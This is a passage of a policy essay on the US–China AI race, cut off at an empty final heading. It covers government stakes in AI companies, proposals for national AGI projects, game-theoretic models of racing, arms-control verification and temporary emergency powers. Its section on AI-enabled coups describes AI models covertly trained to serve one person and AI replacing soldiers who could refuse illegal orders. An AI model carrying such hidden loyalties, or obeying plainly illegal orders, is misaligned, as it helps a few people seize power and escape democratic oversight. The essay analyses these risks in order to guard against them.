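The second Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Many of them produce chips or critical minerals. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump asked Intel for 10 per cent of its shares days after calling for its chief executive to resign. The government did not get a seat on Intel's board, but its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of that company's decisions.

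The US government doesn't own part of OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the public a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). When *Time* asked Trump about taking shares in the laboratories, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake.

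Government shareholdings in AI companies would give citizens part of the profit from a technology that may put some of them out of work, but they would also give the government a financial interest in which company does well. If it owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and nothing of Anthropic, officials who delayed an Anthropic model would raise the value of the government's investment. Cato's Tad DeHaven compares this to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. He also points out that the administration bought its stakes without congressional approval, whereas Congress had authorised the government's 2008 purchases of bank shares.

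### A Manhattan Project for AI

The United States has no single national project to build AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for one in 2024, but Congress has not created it. The proposal involved long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating that would make suppliers fill the project's orders first. The companies would have stayed in private hands, so the proposal stopped well short of nationalisation.

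In his November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission, Trump also compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion and new materials. The mission is a large public AI programme, but it aims for scientific discovery rather than AGI, and it leaves the leading companies separate.

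Trump has ruled out nationalising AI companies. A president who tried it alone would probably lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without Congress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that leaving it to a start-up would be reckless. He argued that private laboratories could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies. He also argued that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might become more powerful than the government, whereas the armed forces have a long-tested chain of command under the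 Constitution. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and expected it to come through contracts or a joint venture rather than a literal takeover, with the researchers moving to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would take a much closer interest in AI. They now use advanced models on classified networks, and in 2026 they decided for a time who could use some of the newest ones. His main prediction has not come true, though its deadline is still a year or two away. The AI companies still compete, and their executives still choose what to build.

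### From power abroad to power at home

Aschenbrenner trusted American institutions to restrain such a project. Katzke and Futerman argue that his own assumptions make this unlikely. Racers believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, but in practice a few people would control the system, perhaps the heads of one company or part of the national security establishment. If they could overpower China's armed forces, they could also overpower domestic opponents, and a coup would become far more likely to succeed. Elections and courts would then survive only if those few people chose to respect them.

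This argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and such a lead would not place anyone outside the authority of the courts.

A decisive advantage abroad might be of little use at home. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet Truman could not use atomic bombs to end a strike or win an election. A superintelligence that was good only at shooting down missiles would be no more useful for ruling Americans. The argument works if the advantage comes from general abilities, such as planning, hacking and commanding thousands of drones, because these could be used at home as well as abroad. Most people who expect superintelligence to defeat a nuclear power probably expect it to have such abilities.

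One remedy is to design a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman think that this would take political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and that a race might not allow enough time or openness for the work.

A separate argument concerns public authority, and it would apply even if the system were compatible with democracy. A government that builds superintelligence quickly, in secret and without consulting the public weakens its claim to be acting for democracy, because the process is unaccountable. The claim that a race rules out public input is overstated, since Congress could debate who should control the system without revealing how to build it.

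### When nobody has to obey

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a small group seize power in its own country. Today, anyone who attempts this needs many helpers, who can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, many of the soldiers held back. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it.

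Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, as Davidson and colleagues point out. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace many of these people. The report describes three ways this could lead to a coup:

- Open loyalty to a leader: a head of state replaces troops and officials with AI systems that obey him whatever he orders.
- Secret loyalty: someone at a developer trains its models to serve him covertly, and the army later installs them without knowing.
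- Exclusive access: a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover that nobody else can match.

The authors think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

A plot becomes safer for the plotters well before AI replaces every accomplice. If each accomplice has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 accomplices and 82 per cent with 20. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller conspiracy would still be easier to keep secret.

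This protection could disappear without anyone planning a coup. Pete Hegseth has called for an "AI-first warfighting force", and an army that fears falling behind China's has good military reasons to automate. Each replaced soldier or clerk is one fewer person who could refuse an illegal order, and a later president would inherit the result. This is a more plausible route from racing to lost liberty than a deliberate plot, and it supports premise 2 because the rivalry creates the reason to automate. This is still a forecast, since armed forces depend on people for most of what they do.

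### The case for public control

Supporters of a government project can reply that private control has the same dangers and fewer safeguards. No voter chose Sam Altman, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees had enough power to overrule the body that was supposed to oversee him, but a company that had automated its research could ignore its employees.

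Congress can stop funding a public project, and its committees can summon the people who run it. Voters can replace the politicians in charge. In November 2026 they gave Democrats control of both houses. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. DeHaven expects them to examine the government's shareholdings too.

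These checks are valuable, but they can be slow. The new Congress will be examining stakes that the administration has already bought in 41 companies. A national project might also be as closed to Congress as the Manhattan Project was. If superintelligence gave its controllers a decisive advantage within months, they could have that advantage before the next election.

### One project or several

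In December 2024, Forethought, the research group behind the coup report, compared a single Western AGI project with several. Merging the projects would end the race among American companies, and a longer lead over China might let the combined project slow down for safety. But pooling their chips and researchers could alarm China into racing harder. A single project would be easier to guard but a more tempting target for spies. Forethought leaned tentatively against merging, mainly because one project would concentrate so much power.

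With several projects, more people have the chance to misuse powerful AI, but each would face rivals with comparable systems. Suppose the leaders of any project have a 2 per cent chance of attempting to seize power. If there is only one project and an attempt would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the risk of a successful coup is 1.6 per cent. With five projects, the chance that at least one group tries rises to almost 10 per cent. If the other four can stop nine attempts in ten, the overall risk falls to about 1 per cent. If they can stop only eight in ten, it is 1.9 per cent, and the single project is safer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the case for several projects depends on how well rivals can restrain one another. They could do so only while their systems were close in ability, so four competitors would help very little if one company automated its research and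 pulled far ahead.

Companies racing to build AI might also cut corners on safety, which is a reason for some state direction even if the companies stay separate. Congress could require the armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, to let outsiders test it for secret loyalties, and to accept only systems that refuse plainly illegal orders. These conditions would protect self-government, so premise 3 is not true of every kind of state direction. A president who wanted obedient systems would resist the conditions, and so might a general who feared that a machine would wrongly refuse a lawful order in battle.

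## Whether winning requires these measures

Premise 2, that racing brings secrecy, surveillance and state direction, has two readings. The necessity claim is that a democracy cannot win without these measures. The adoption claim is that a racing government will adopt them in the name of winning, whether or not they help.

Refuting the claim that winning requires these measures would not refute the claim that a democracy racing an autocracy would adopt them. The US government interned Japanese Americans as a war measure, though nobody has shown that this helped to defeat Japan.

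The two claims also call for different remedies. A government has to weigh the damage from a necessary measure against its benefit, but it can race without a useless one. A critic who wants to call off the whole race because of useless measures must also show that no law or election would stop a racing government from adopting them.

### Openness as an advantage

Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) makes the best historical case against the necessity claim. A garrison state is a country organised around preparing for war. Many Americans expected the Cold War to produce one, because governments that fear war usually raise taxes, draft soldiers, take control of industry and suppress dissent. Friedberg called the Cold War "a sustained competition in power creation" (quoted on the Alexander Hamilton Society's page for the book). He argued that the United States won partly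 because its citizens would not let the state take all of these measures.

Friedberg examined taxation, conscription, industrial planning, scientific research and arms manufacturing. The American state grew in the early Cold War, but domestic opponents, some acting on principle and others out of self-interest, limited its growth. Congress, for example, repeatedly declined to give Truman the universal military training he wanted. This opposition protected the country's economic vitality, its technological lead and public support for the contest, while the highly centralised Soviet Union fell behind.

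The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with Michael Hogan, whose *A Cross of Iron* represents the common academic view that the United States did build a garrison state. The United States also had other advantages, including an economy roughly twice the size of the Soviet one and richer allies. Friedberg's evidence is mostly about money, soldiers and factories. The FBI was running COINTELPRO during the Cold War, so the American victory can't show what would have happened without secret surveillance.

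His thesis fits one feature of the AI race well. In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development, but companies and universities did most of the work. A government can therefore spend heavily on a technology without running the organisations that develop it. But China may not repeat the Soviet failure, because it has private technology companies that compete fiercely with one another.

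Schneier on Security's *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies* argues that a surveillance state's data helps it less in AI than people suppose. The essay's example is AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind that learned the board game Go from a large number of human games and then by playing against itself. In 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind built AlphaZero, whose better algorithms made human games unnecessary. The essay also predicts that open research will beat secret research, because scientists who publish can build on one another's work.

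The essay predates large language models, and only its argument about surveillance remains convincing. Companies trained the leading language models largely on public text and code, without police files or a nation's private messages. But the companies now publish much less about their methods and spend sums that few universities could afford.

Surveillance data has helped companies in at least one narrower field, facial recognition. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. Those whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later developed more commercial software. So a democracy that keeps such video from companies to protect its citizens' privacy may fall behind in facial recognition, though it could still lead in general-purpose models.

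Open countries can also recruit from their rivals. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. But Katzke and Futerman expect that isolating a superintelligence project from outside networks and watching its staff closely would deter some of the people it needed.

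A country also has to put AI to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first, and that China has been weaker at spreading technology than its research record suggests. If he is right, secrecy directly hurts a country's chances of winning, because a hospital or a factory can't use a model that the government reserves for approved customers.

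More recent evidence is less favourable to the United States. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) credits China with over 70 per cent of the world's AI patent filings and says it is ahead in applying AI, while American researchers dominate the most-cited papers. Patent counts are a poor measure of use, since Chinese authorities long subsidised filings. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in software and commercial tools, and China ahead in "physical AI", which includes robots.

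### What a rival can steal, copy and mobilise

Defenders of the necessity claim reply that an open country lets its rival benefit from research the rival didn't do. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities by distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its figures show how much a rival can try to learn without stealing any weights.

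The risk of theft justifies guarding the weights and checking the people who handle them. Distillation is harder to stop, because the company has to examine what its millions of paying customers ask to find the ones copying its model. That is a kind of surveillance, but a company can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions without building a file on anyone's politics.

An autocracy can also direct money into AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that the state-controlled Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment in AI. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. State lending can fill part of that gap, though officials may also lend to companies that private investors were right to avoid.

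China's recent progress isn't clear evidence for central control either. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes companies that responded to American limits on chip sales with more efficient models, better software and weaker chips that the rules still allowed. Many of them publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An autocracy can evidently tolerate open technology while it censors politics, which counts against the argument that openness in research depends on free institutions.

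The same American chip controls show that a government can hinder a rival without treating its own citizens worse. They are a form of state direction, since they restrict whom companies can sell to. But the rules are public, and Congress and the chipmakers argue about them openly.

The claim that winning requires these measures is strongest for securing model weights and unreleased methods. It is weakest for mass surveillance of citizens, since nobody has shown that it produces better general-purpose AI. State direction falls in between, because public money and faster approval of power plants might matter a great deal, while threats to executives probably don't.

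### How companies have used the race

The adoption claim depends more on politics than on technology. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) investigates it by studying how technology companies and their allies have used the race with China to seek policies. It compares what they said publicly about the race, for example in congressional hearings, industry papers and newspaper advertisements, with the policies they wanted.

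An article in Transformer traces much of the history from 2017, when China announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A year later, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he said that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could put America behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large defence contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

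The Biden administration used the race to justify tighter controls on chips, and the Trump administration then used it to justify cutting regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that AI companies made similar arguments in their advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Anthropic and Google also cited competition.

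This history shows who invoked China and what they got, but not what would have happened otherwise. The Pentagon more than doubled its AI budget, but it might have done so simply because AI had improved. Much of what the companies wanted was lighter regulation, which is nearly the opposite of state direction. The history best supports the adoption claim where the two overlap, as in Zuckerberg's testimony, because removing limits on facial recognition makes surveillance easier.

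An interested party may still be right, so its interest is a reason to check its claims. The Transformer article accepts that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it. Not all the policies serve the people who promote the story, either, since chip controls cost American chipmakers sales.

The evidence on whether China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, and cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors created almost all of the narrative of such a race. But in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. American Enterprise Institute critics of a pause were quick to cite this plan. One company's plan is not a national programme, although the Chinese government could turn it into one.

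Talk of a race could also cause one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. Contributors to a Cambridge anthology share this fear, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, and add that such talk could endanger the values it is supposed to protect.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

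A democracy could avoid these measures by not racing. The usual objection is that China would race anyway. That depends partly on what each side gains by racing alone, and game theorists distinguish two situations, the trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the American scores in each, and China's are the same with the roles reversed. The trust dilemma scores are Katzke and Futerman's, and the prisoner's dilemma scores are invented to match.

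| What happens | US score in a prisoner's dilemma | US score in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 12 | 2 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States scores 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China reasons the same way, so both race and score 1, although each would have scored 10 if both had held back.

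In a trust dilemma, a country is still better off racing if the other side races. But if China holds back, the United States scores 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. So neither country has a reason to race unless it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, because even a country that raced alone would risk an attack by frightened rivals, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They don't extend this argument to ordinary AI, for which they think arms control is unlikely to work because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart.

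Under their scores, holding back also requires fairly little trust. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, about 11 per cent.

That result depends on losing alone being only slightly worse than racing together. Someone who agrees with Karp about defeat might score losing alone at minus 100 and keep the other numbers the same. The United States would then need to be about 93 per cent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race to superintelligence would probably be a disaster for both sides, so the score for racing together should fall too. Lowering it to minus 99 would bring the required probability back to one-ninth. The disagreement is therefore about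 how much safer it is to join such a race than to stay out while a rival races.

The two countries may also have different scores. American voters could lose their free institutions if power became concentrated. China's leaders have no such institutions to lose, but they could lose their own positions, since whoever controlled a Chinese superintelligence might remove them.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the situation itself can change. It depends on how close the rivals are, how much the winner gains, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain everyone is about building one. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the numbers, there are four possible outcomes:

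- Both countries pause, because each fears catastrophe more than defeat.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the trust dilemma.
- The leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.

The last outcome is most likely when the two countries are nearly level, and many observers describe the United States and China in roughly this way. The outcome could change if a catastrophe would be bad enough. As a simplified example, suppose a country is certain to win if it races, but racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1 and pausing is worth 0, racing is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe. The country should therefore pause if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

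Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause "currently appears limited", but they think it is growing as people become more worried about AI. They cite open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and commissioned polling on it, so they too have a stake in the answer. The paper's evidence also mostly concerns scientists and the public in the West, whereas the model depends on what both countries' leaders believe.

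### Pacing the race

Governments and companies can also slow AI development without stopping it. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown.

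Amodei's proposal shifts emphasis from 2024, when he wanted democracies to race ahead together and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Outside evaluators would also reduce the secrecy that critics fear, since people the company doesn't control would see its unreleased models. Coordinating the pace is harder because American competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Chinese companies would not be bound by the agreement. The leading companies might also favor a slower pace because it would protect their lead.

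Rendall and colleagues would start with a smaller step, collaboration between the United States and China on making AI safe. They think this could happen even if the two countries never agreed to limit AI, since whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that restraint is in America's own interest, because a war with a near-equal rival would do the United States great harm.

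The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

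Talks and an incident channel don't limit what either country may build. Washington and Moscow set up their crisis hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree to limit their long-range missiles. The hotline still helped each side avoid misreading the other, and an AI channel could do the same if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network.

### Whether an agreement would need surveillance too

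An agreement to hold back would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which would be visible to satellites. They would add outside auditors, whistleblowers and chips that help verify how people use them. They argue that the checks need not be perfect, because neither side gains by cheating in a trust dilemma.

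Katzke and Futerman acknowledge a difficulty that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found in arms control generally. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but a country that shows them too much may expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for most technologies, because countries could keep its data centres separate from those that serve their armed forces.

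An agreement not to race might become harder to enforce without widespread surveillance. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary data centres, and perhaps individual researchers. A democracy that had left the race to avoid surveillance might end up adopting it anyway to enforce the agreement.

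A country can allow intrusive inspections without watching its citizens. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors kept watch outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah for years, and Americans did the same at a Soviet plant. These inspections concerned particular factories, and the Senate had debated and approved the treaty. The American law that carries out the ban on chemical weapons further protects private companies by requiring the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses to let inspectors in.

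Similar rules would work for AI as long as the dangerous projects remained large. The democracy would still be at a disadvantage in one respect. American reporters and whistleblowers would help China check on the United States, while China's censors would make it much harder for the United States to check on China. The United States would therefore need more access to Chinese data centres than China needed to American ones, and Beijing would have to agree to that.

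## The reply that the measures can be temporary

Guarding model weights and vetting the people who handle them may well help a democracy win an AI race. A defender of such measures can admit that they damage free institutions while in force and still reject premise 4, that the damage lasts. On this view, a free people may suspend some of its liberties to save the constitutional order that secures them all, and restore them when the danger has passed. In 1861, after letting the army hold people without bringing them before a judge, Abraham Lincoln asked Congress whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted, and the government go to pieces, to avoid violating that one.

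The defender doesn't have to be certain that the liberties will return, but needs to be surer of it the more harm the measures would do by becoming permanent. The surveillance powers in the earlier example raise the chance of victory from 50 to 60 per cent, but cut its value from 100 points to 80 if they become permanent, or to 95 if they lapse. If the chance that they lapse is *q*, adopting them has an expected value of 48 + 9*q*, compared with 50 for refusing, so they are worth adopting if *q* is above about 22 per cent. If permanent powers would instead cut the value of victory to 40, *q* would have to be above about 79 per cent.

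### Rome, Lincoln and Rossiter

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself. The dictator served for at most six months, could not renew his term and depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the six-month limit.

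The limit on a Roman dictator's term worked as long as other Romans could enforce it. The office fell out of use after 202 BC. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, his army had already taken Rome, and he accepted no fixed term. He resigned within about three years, but nobody could have forced him to. In 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

Lincoln made his best-known defence of temporary measures during the Civil War. In May 1863 a Union general arrested Clement Vallandigham, an Ohio Democrat who had made a speech against the war. It was one of an estimated 13,000 to 38,000 military arrests of civilians. Democrats in Albany, led by Erastus Corning, protested. Lincoln, in *To Erastus Corning et al*, replied that he could not believe Americans would lose free speech and jury trials in peacetime because of arrests during a rebellion. He could no more believe that a man "could contract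 so strong an appetite for emetics during temporary illness" that he kept taking them in health. (Emetics are drugs that cause vomiting.)

Lincoln also had a precedent. After the battle of New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson kept the city under martial law. He arrested the author of a hostile newspaper article, the lawyer who tried to free him, and the judge who ordered the army to justify holding him. When official news of peace arrived, Jackson released his prisoners, and the judge fined him $1,000, which he paid. Congress refunded the money with interest nearly thirty years later. Lincoln saw no lasting harm to anyone's rights from the episode.

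Lincoln's comparison with medicine has a weakness. A patient stops taking an emetic because he is the one who vomits, but the officials who order arrests don't go to jail themselves and may find the power useful. Lincoln also assumed that uprisings "will succeed or fail in no great length of time", and the Civil War ended within two years of his letter. He treated a very broad group of people as suspect, writing that a man who "stands by and says nothing" while others discuss the government's peril is sure to help the enemy unless hindered. By that standard, an engineer at an AI laboratory could fall under suspicion for saying nothing about China.

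The political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to derive rules from such cases. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he compared emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that democracies sometimes need it. He wrote that no sacrifice was too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself".

Rossiter set out eleven criteria. A government should take emergency powers only when they are indispensable to saving the constitutional order, and someone other than the people who will hold the powers should make that decision. The powers should have a legal basis and go no further than the crisis requires. People from every group that supports the constitution should take part in using them, and should answer for what they do. The other five criteria are about ending the emergency:

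- the government provides for the end at the start
- no measure is permanent in character or effect
- someone other than the power-holders decides when to stop
- the powers do not outlast the crisis
- the country returns as completely as possible to its earlier condition

Germany showed why Rossiter cared who declares an emergency. Its constitution let the president do so himself, and in February 1933 Hitler's government had the president suspend civil liberties, which the Nazis never restored. Rossiter also feared that emergency powers might become normal in the atomic age.

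Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows armies to kill innocent people deliberately only in a "supreme emergency", when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thought the threat of a Nazi victory met this test in 1940, when Britain fought almost alone and had little except bombers to strike Germany with. In his view the exception no longer applied by about 1942, once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. But Britain kept using the huge bomber force it had built, and its bombers killed most of their German victims after that, including those at Dresden in February 1945.

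Many people who want to race fear a defeat that would be terrible but is still some years away, so it does not yet meet Walzer's condition that the danger be imminent as well as grave. They can answer that a government that waits until its rival is weeks from superintelligence will have waited too long. That is a reason to prepare early, but if officials may treat any sufficiently grave future danger as imminent, the condition no longer restricts them.

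### Three ways to keep an emergency short

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote with terrorism in mind, and his main example is a power to detain suspects without the usual evidence. He would let the president act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Renewing it for two more months would take 60 per cent of the vote, the next two months would take 70 per cent, and every renewal after that would take 80 per cent.

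Suppose spies copy an American laboratory's best model, and a legislature of 100 members votes 92 to 8 for a two-month emergency. It renews the emergency by 74 to 26, and then by 72 to 28. A third renewal requires 80 per cent, but the vote is 69 to 31, so the emergency ends after about six months, although more than two-thirds of the members wanted to keep it.

Ackerman intends the rising threshold to affect behaviour well before the last vote. A president who will soon need his opponents' support has a reason to use his powers sparingly. A legislator who backed the emergency twice can vote against it the third time without looking weak. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document, since members can't judge a renewal if the government decides what they see.

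A dominant party could defeat this design. South Africa requires 60 per cent for later renewals, and in 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly, enough to renew on its own. A simple majority could also repeal the whole scheme. Ackerman imagines a renewal that fails despite a vote of 75 to 25 in favour, after which the frustrated majority tries to repeal the law. He hopes voters would recognise this as panic.

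His rule for restarting an emergency leaves another gap. Once an emergency lapses, the vote needed to declare a new one falls as fast as it rose, so a party with 51 votes could declare an emergency, lose the renewal after two months, wait two months and declare another. Unless the courts objected, it would hold emergency powers for half of every year. Ackerman would release and compensate detainees when each emergency ended, but an agency could switch off a surveillance system and keep it for the next one.

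Ackerman also designed the scheme for attacks that frighten a country without threatening its government's survival. He concedes that a much broader grant of power may be plausible when the state is fighting for its life, and people who expect a Chinese superintelligence to mean total defeat would say that the race with China is such a fight. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted the whole approach and complained about the talk at the time of "leaving the Constitution behind". Ackerman admits that officials who have an emergency law available may use it for middling crises.

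Oren Gross, another law professor, proposed in 2003 to leave the law as it is and let officials break it. Under his proposal, an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a disaster should commit it, admit it openly and let the public judge. Legislators could then pass a law to protect her, or prosecutors could charge her. Because she can't know which will happen, she has a reason to act only when the need is great. Courts also don't have to stretch the law to excuse her. Jackson's fine and refund show roughly how this could work.

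The proposal depends on officials confessing. If an agency secretly used AI to read Americans' messages, nobody could ratify or punish what it did. Ackerman worries that officials would instead boast of their lawlessness, stir up more panic and never return to the law. The threat of punishment is also weaker than it looks, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

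Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, are simpler and far more common. They are valuable because they require a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, to act. Repealing an ordinary American law requires both houses of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If the law has a sunset clause, either house can let it expire by not voting to renew it.

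But a simple majority can renew a law with a sunset clause as often as it likes, and legislators may fear being blamed for the next attack if they let a power lapse. The power may also continue after the law expires, as the collection of messages under Section 702 has done. A sunset clause is weakest when the president is the one who renews the power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency lapses after a year, but Ackerman points out that the president can continue it by publishing a notice and informing Congress.

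An absolute time limit prevents endless renewal. Poland's constitution, for example, allows an emergency to last 90 days and to be extended once, for 60 more. Ackerman objects that the danger may outlast the legal limit, which would tempt the government to ignore the law.

### Four tests for a temporary measure

A promise that a measure is temporary is more believable if the measure passes four tests:

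- **A recognisable end.** Ordinary people can tell when the danger is over, as they could when the Confederate armies surrendered.
- **Someone else to declare it.** The people who hold the power do not decide when it stops.
- **Measures that can be undone.** Ending the measure restores roughly what people had before.
- **No strong interest in continuing.** The people in charge lose little by giving the power up, which is what Lincoln's comparison with emetics takes for granted.

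The table applies them to three measures that a government might adopt in an AI race.

| Test | Classified research | Domestic surveillance system | Single national AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable end | Yes for one discovery, such as a flaw that engineers then fix; no for a whole field | Only if it serves a particular investigation | Perhaps, if Congress sets a goal at which it stops |
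| Someone else to declare it | Not usually, since agencies classify their own work | Congress or a court, if they know enough about it | Congress, by cutting off the money |
| Can be undone | Largely, by publishing | Partly, because copies and fear may remain | Yes at first, but perhaps not once the system is very powerful |
| No strong interest in continuing | Doubtful, since secrecy hides mistakes | No, because the system is useful for other purposes | No, because it gives its leaders great power |

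The reply works best for classified research, and a deadline for publication would strengthen it. President Clinton's 1995 order on secrecy made many historical records public automatically after 25 years, unless officials exempted them. A method of training AI may be out of date in two or three years, so its deadline could be much shorter. Later publication can't undo an election in which voters didn't know what the government had built, which is a reason to publish capabilities sooner than methods.

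A surveillance system is harder to dismantle. An agency could delete the messages it collected but keep a model trained on them, or the loyalty ratings the model produced, so auditors would have to look for both. The system would also gain supporters over time. If software bought to find Chinese spies also helped police find kidnappers, a legislator who voted to switch it off would seem to be helping kidnappers.

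The Manhattan Project gives some hope that a national AI project could be temporary. Under an act of Congress, the army handed it over to a civilian commission on 1 January 1947. But the work continued, and Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons. An AI project could end more completely if the government returned its researchers and chips to private companies. The government would have to do this while the project's leaders still depended on people who could refuse to obey them.

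### Whether an AI race has an end

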